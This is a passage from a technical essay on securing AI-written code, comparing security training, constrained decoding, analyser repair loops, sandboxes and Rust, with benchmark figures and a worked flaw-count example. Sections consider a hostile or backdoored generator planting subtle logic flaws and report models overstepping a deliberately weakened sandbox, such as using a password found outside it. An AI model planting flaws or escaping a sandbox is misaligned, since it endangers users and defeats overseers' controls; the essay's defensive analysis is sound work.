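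Teaching a model to write secure code did not make it broadly misaligned, which is encouraging for security training. But Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, as can happen with any narrow training, so developers should still check for it.

### What each constraint guarantees against a hostile author

Memory safety holds up best when the model cannot be assumed to mean well. If a project forbids unsafe code and the model cannot change that setting, the compiler enforces the same rules whatever the model intends. The private fields of `Vec` are safe too, since outside code could change them only by using `unsafe`.

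Libraries are the weak point. Most of the bugs that Momeu and Sen found in them occur only when a program uses the library in an unusual way. Honest authors seldom write such programs, but a hostile author could do so on purpose. The project therefore also has to control which libraries the generator may use, and treat an unsound library as a vulnerability even if no existing program misuses it.

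A sandbox depends even less on the honesty of the code's author. Amazon built Firecracker to run code from its customers, which is close to the situation Kern excludes. The default limits on OpenAI's Codex would stop two of the three *Kerkoporta* commands. The agent could not change a start-up file outside the project's folder, and the attacker could not connect to the machine. The agent could still delete the project, because it needs permission to edit the project's files, so the team would need a copy elsewhere.

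These limits don't cover the finished program, which needs a sandbox of its own and could still misuse any data it handles.

Constraints guarantee almost nothing about subtle logic. A hostile author could leave the ownership check out of `get_invoice`, or add a condition to `authorise` that lets one particular customer read every invoice. Either change would compile, and a reviewer who found it might take it for an honest mistake. If a trusted person wrote `authorise` and stopped the generator from editing it, the generator's code could fetch Alice's invoice only when she was entitled to see it, but it could still copy the invoice to a page anyone can open. A formal proof would prevent this only if the specification restricted where invoices may go, and a hostile author who also wrote the specification could leave that restriction out.

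Constraints help less if the model might be hostile. If half of a model's accidental flaws belong to bug classes that a language rules out, switching to that language removes about half of them. But a hostile model needs only one flaw and can choose it from the remaining classes, so the switch may not prevent an attack. It can still limit the damage if the language rules out memory flaws, which tend to be the most dangerous.

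Security training offers even less protection against a hostile generator, since a backdoor can survive further training and go unnoticed in tests.

### A sandbox with deliberate gaps

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer Claude models overstepped a deliberately weakened sandbox far less often than an earlier one did. This suggests that a model's behaviour matters a great deal when a sandbox has gaps. The earlier model was not necessarily hostile, since an agent may use a password it finds outside the sandbox simply because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

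A team whose sandbox has gaps depends partly on the model that writes its code, so its security could change whenever it switches models. Better training makes a model less likely to overstep, but closing a gap blocks that route for every model, including one with a backdoor that its developer never found.

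## How the two approaches combine, with a worked comparison

Security training acts before the model writes anything, while compilers and sandboxes act on code it has already written. Two methods work in between. Constrained decoding enforces a rule as the model chooses each token, and a repair loop sends compiler or analyser errors back to the model so it can try again. Neither changes the model's weights, but how well they work depends heavily on the model.

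### Blocking tokens that break a rule

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual way to constrain this step, which many open and commercial tools already use to produce structured output. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to one:

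P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u) if token t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all allowed tokens u. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied this to TypeScript's type rules. In one of their examples, the model has written this much:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects text, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which does not compile. Suppose the model gave the comma a probability of 0.6, `.toString` 0.3 and another valid continuation 0.1. Enforcing the type rules reduces the comma's probability to zero and raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The model will then probably write `num.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

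An ordinary compiler cannot be used to decide which tokens to allow, because it rejects any unfinished program. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a checker that determines whether an unfinished program can still be completed into a valid one. It tracks the variables and their types, and searches for a chain of operations that converts the current type to the required one. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step was so slow that every task ran out of time. Their software instead draws one token, checks it, and draws another only if the check fails. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time.

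In tests of six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of small programming problems, type errors caused about 94% of the compilation failures. Enforcing grammar alone could therefore have prevented at most 9.0% of the failures on one set and 4.8% on the other. Enforcing types prevented 74.8% and 56.0%, but the number of working programs rose by only 3.5%, and generation took 39–52% longer.

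### When the checker rejects good code

Those results make the method look better than it is, because Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and applied the constraint only to the rest, since their checker covers just part of TypeScript. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) used the same six models but applied the checker to every program. The models usually wrote fewer working programs with the checker than without it. For Qwen2.5 32B, the share of working programs fell from 82.3% to 72.3% on one benchmark.

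The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 valid programs that one model had written without the constraint. One of these called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is`, could not finish the name, and so wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

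Training can reduce this problem. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward two models for code that the checker accepts. Afterward, the checker accepted 92% of their unconstrained programs, up from 72%. On the same benchmark, Qwen's constrained score recovered by about 5 points to 77%, still short of the 82% it achieved without the constraint. The smaller model's gap closed mainly because its unconstrained score fell. The training tasks came from the benchmarks used for testing, so the benefit on new tasks may be smaller.

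Constrained decoding with a checker that accepts all valid code improved results on TOML, a simple format for configuration files, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Weaker models have more to gain because they make more of the mistakes that the checker prevents.

### Constraints aimed at security

TypeScript's rules would not stop SQL injection, since a query built by joining pieces of text has a valid type. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) instead wrote security constraints in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. Each constraint is a phrase that the code must contain or avoid. For example, code that accesses an array must include a bounds check with the names of the index and the size filled in. Their software develops several partial programs in parallel, steers some towards the required phrases and blocks the forbidden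 phrases.

They tested the method on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python, with and without the training method SVEN:

| Model and method | Working code | Secure and working code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | 55.2% | 36.3% |
| CodeGen with constraints | 61.1% | 51.3% |
| CodeGen with SVEN and constraints | 54.2% | 46.3% |

The combination did worse than the constraints alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because SVEN had made the model worse at writing working code. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a second security measure always helps.

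The comparison is also unfair to SVEN. A person chose the required phrases for each task, knowing which flaw the task might lead to, and SVEN did not have that information. Including the required phrases doesn't guarantee that a program is secure. Even with the constraints, only 56% of CodeGen's working answers passed the security checks, because a bounds check doesn't prevent the flaw if it is in the wrong place.

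Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, constrain what C code does instead of which phrases it contains. Consider this unfinished function:

```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The request for memory may fail, which leaves `x` without valid memory to point to, and `num` may be zero. The model can't repair either mistake with later code. AGDecode translates the partial program into logical conditions and uses an automatic solver to determine whether any safe completion exists. If none does, AGDecode rejects the token and the model has to choose another, such as one that begins a check.

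AGDecode covers null pointers, division by zero and uninitialised variables. It has no model of memory, so it cannot prevent the buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs that matter most in C. Between 22% and 25% of the solver's checks hit the five-second limit, and in the experiments the software let those tokens through because a later check might still show whether the code was safe. Its guarantee is therefore much weaker in practice than in theory. For new code, Rust's compiler already covers more kinds of bugs and checks for them faster.

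Diffusion language models draft a whole program at once and refine it in stages, so an analyser can check the draft and have the model rewrite only the suspicious parts. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) report that this raised the secure-and-functional rate on the CWEval benchmark from a very low 12.0% to 34.3%.

Anyone can run a repair loop, but constrained decoding usually needs the model's token probabilities. If a commercial model gives customers only finished text, its provider would have to add the constraint.

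### Sending errors back to the model

The simplest repair loop uses a compiler. Mündler and colleagues collected 292 programs that had failed to compile and gave each model the code and the error message. After one attempt, the weakest model had failed to fix 194 programs, and the two strongest had failed to fix 36 each. Adding type constraints to the repair cut these figures to 103 for the weakest and to 13 and 15 for the two strongest. A modern agent would make far more than one attempt, and Bun's agents worked through some 16,000 errors.

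Static analysers are less reliable guides. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared several feedback loops on three open models. Their method, Steering, runs an analyser after each line of Python. If the analyser raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a suggested fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. FDSP runs the analyser on the finished program, then has the model propose repairs based on the report. Self-Refine uses the model's criticism of its own code instead of an analyser.

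The most capable of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, gave these results on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks:

| Method | Working code | Secure and working code | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

All three methods improved security but reduced the amount of code that worked. Self-Refine did almost as well as the others, so much of the benefit came from a second look at the code rather than from the analyser. The analyser mainly saved tokens, since Steering needed less than a tenth as many as Self-Refine.

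RiskyPy is also close to a best case, because its creators kept only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a model's solution. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark without that filter, 62–87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those. A loop cannot fix flaws its analyser misses, and none of the methods significantly improved the models' results on SecEvalPlus. The two weaker models did not benefit significantly on any benchmark.

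An analyser can also flag code that the task requires. BaxBench requires each web server to accept connections from outside its container, but one of the analyser's rules flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to prioritise the task. Steering therefore reduced DeepSeek's secure-and-functional rate on BaxBench from 38.9% to 28.6%. Fewer attacks on the applications succeeded, but largely because many of the applications could no longer be reached.

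Grading with the same tool would have hidden most of these problems. On RiskyPy, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and raised no warnings rose 47 points with Steering, from 10.0% to 57.1%. The gain was only 12 points when a separate language model judged security. That judge is also imprecise, since two human experts who rated 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

Any loop needs fewer retries when the model writes better code. *SecureForge* (2026) ran a loop of up to 36 retries and found that models needed fewer of them with a system prompt optimised for security. If attempts are independent, a model that breaks a rule half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that breaks it a tenth of the time needs about 1.1. When a rule is reliably enforced, as Rust's ban on dangling references is, training the model to follow it saves time and money but adds little safety, because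 the compiler would have rejected the bad attempts.

### A million lines of C++

A rough calculation shows how many flaws each approach might remove. Suppose agents are about to write a million lines of C++ for a new product. This code would contain 1,000 memory-safety flaws at the density Google gives for Android's C and C++. If these make up 70% of all flaws, as Microsoft has reported for its own software, the total is 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,429. The other 429 are of kinds that Rust does not prevent.

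For training, the example uses the SecCoderX results from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. On CyberSecEval, the share of insecure answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 38.5% to 30.6%, or 0.795 times the original rate. For Rust, the example assumes that all the memory flaws disappear.

| Choice | Calculation | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| C++, no security training | 1,000 ÷ 0.7 | 1,429 |
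| C++, security training | 1,429 × 0.795 | 1,136 |
| Rust, no security training | 1,429 × 0.3 | 429 |
| Rust, security training | 1,429 × 0.3 × 0.795 | 341 |

More generally, let N be the number of flaws, s the share in classes that the constraint removes, and t the share that training removes. Training alone leaves N(1 − t) flaws, the constraint alone leaves N(1 − s), and both together leave N(1 − s)(1 − t). The constraint removes more flaws than training when s is greater than t, as it is here, where s is 70% for Rust and t is about 20%.

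N cancels out of this comparison, so the ranking doesn't depend on Google's density, which is probably too high for typical C++. Rust would still have the lower total if it removed more than about 29% of the memory flaws (0.205 ÷ 0.7). If careless agents put a fifth of their code in unsafe blocks and those lines were as flawed as C++, 200 memory flaws would remain and the total would be 629, well below 1,136.

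Most teams do not train their own models, so in practice they decide whether to add Rust to whatever training their model already has. In this example, switching to Rust removes another 795 flaws. A laboratory that trains a model instead decides whether to add training to whatever language the team uses. That training removes 292 flaws from this product if the team uses C++ but only 88 if it uses Rust. However, the training also benefits the laboratory's other customers, while the switch to Rust helps only this product.

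### What the calculation assumes

The calculation uses a rate per prompt instead of a density per line. A benchmark counts an answer with three flaws as one insecure answer, so training that removed two of the three would not improve the score. On the other hand, the test prompts are designed to provoke particular flaws, and training may help more with those than with ordinary work. Analysers can also mark broken code as secure, as Tessa and colleagues found. This is less of a concern for this figure, because the model's functionality score on the same benchmark rose slightly.

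It also assumes that training helps equally with every class of flaw. The combination would leave 429 flaws if all 292 that training removes were memory flaws, since Rust would have removed those anyway, and 137 if none of them were. A laboratory whose customers use safe languages should therefore concentrate its security training on flaws that compilers don't catch, such as missing authorisation.

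The calculation also ignores severity. Memory-safety flaws made up a much larger share of Android's critical vulnerabilities than of the total, so counting only critical flaws would increase Rust's lead. In a web application, however, the most damaging flaw may be a missing authorisation check, in which case Rust's advantage would matter little.

The training figure is the least certain input. In SecCoderX's own tests on three models and two benchmarks, training removed from 1% to 26% of insecure answers. For the model in this example, it removed 20% on CyberSecEval but under 8% on CWEval. Rust does better than training at every point in that range.

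SVEN, an older method, reportedly cut CodeGen's insecure answers by 81%, but only for bug classes it had trained on. A cut that large would reverse the result, leaving 269 flaws in the million lines, fewer than Rust's 429. When Fu and colleagues retested SVEN on 34 classes with ordinary sampling, the insecure share fell from about 46% to 28%, a reduction of 39%. The share of answers that were both secure and working rose only from 26.1% to 29.1%.

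### A Python web backend

For a web backend in Python, by contrast, training is clearly the better approach. Python already manages memory automatically, so changing the language would remove almost none of the backend's flaws, and s is close to zero.

A safe query library is a better constraint to consider. In the audit of 200 live AI-written applications, injection flaws, including cross-site scripting, made up 16.8% of the total. Most of those applications used JavaScript or TypeScript, but Python has similar weaknesses. Suppose a backend has 1,000 flaws in the same proportions, and a query library and a page-template library together prevent every injection flaw:

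| Choice | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 |
| Memory-safe language | About 1,000 |
| Safe query and template libraries | 832 |
| Security training | 795 |
| Libraries and security training | 662 |

Training leaves slightly fewer flaws, but the difference is too small to trust. With the CWEval result, training would leave 924 flaws, more than the libraries would. The comparison also depends on the application. SQL injection may account for far more than 20% of the flaws in a reporting tool that builds hundreds of queries from users' input, and for none in a service with three fixed queries.

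Unlike moving to Rust, adopting a safe library doesn't require rewriting the whole program, and a team can combine it with a better-trained model. Further constraints, such as a framework that makes every function declare who may call it, can raise s. Each one makes constraining the environment more competitive with training, but someone has to write it first.

### Stronger training and more code

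Training may improve. If it halved the number of flaws, the break-even point would rise to 50%. The million lines of C++ would then have 714 flaws with training, 429 if written in Rust instead, and 214 with both. Rust would still lead, but by much less. The web backend would have 500 flaws with training and 832 with the libraries, so training would be better there.

ProSec halved CodeLlama's vulnerable outputs, but the model also produced much less working code. Achieving the same reduction on real projects instead of benchmark prompts, with no loss of functionality, would be a substantial advance on the published results for small models.

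More code changes the totals but not the ranking. If AI doubles the volume to two million lines, every figure doubles:

| Choice | One million lines | Two million lines |
|---|---|---|
| C++, no security training | 1,429 | 2,857 |
| C++, security training | 1,136 | 2,273 |
| Rust, no security training | 429 | 857 |
| Rust, security training | 341 | 682 |

With training alone, the doubled codebase has 59% more flaws than the original million lines had with no protection, while in Rust it has 40% fewer. If the volume of code grows by a factor of g, a measure has to remove at least 1 − 1/g of the flaws to keep their number from rising. For a doubling, that is 50%, which Rust achieves in this example but training at its present rate does not.

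Cable reported fourteenfold growth in code committed to GitHub, for which the threshold is 93%. In this example, Rust and training together remove only 76% of flaws, which would leave about 4,800 in fourteen million lines. If the team adopted Rust first, it would account for more than four-fifths of the reduction. The remaining flaws would all be of a kind that Rust's compiler accepts.
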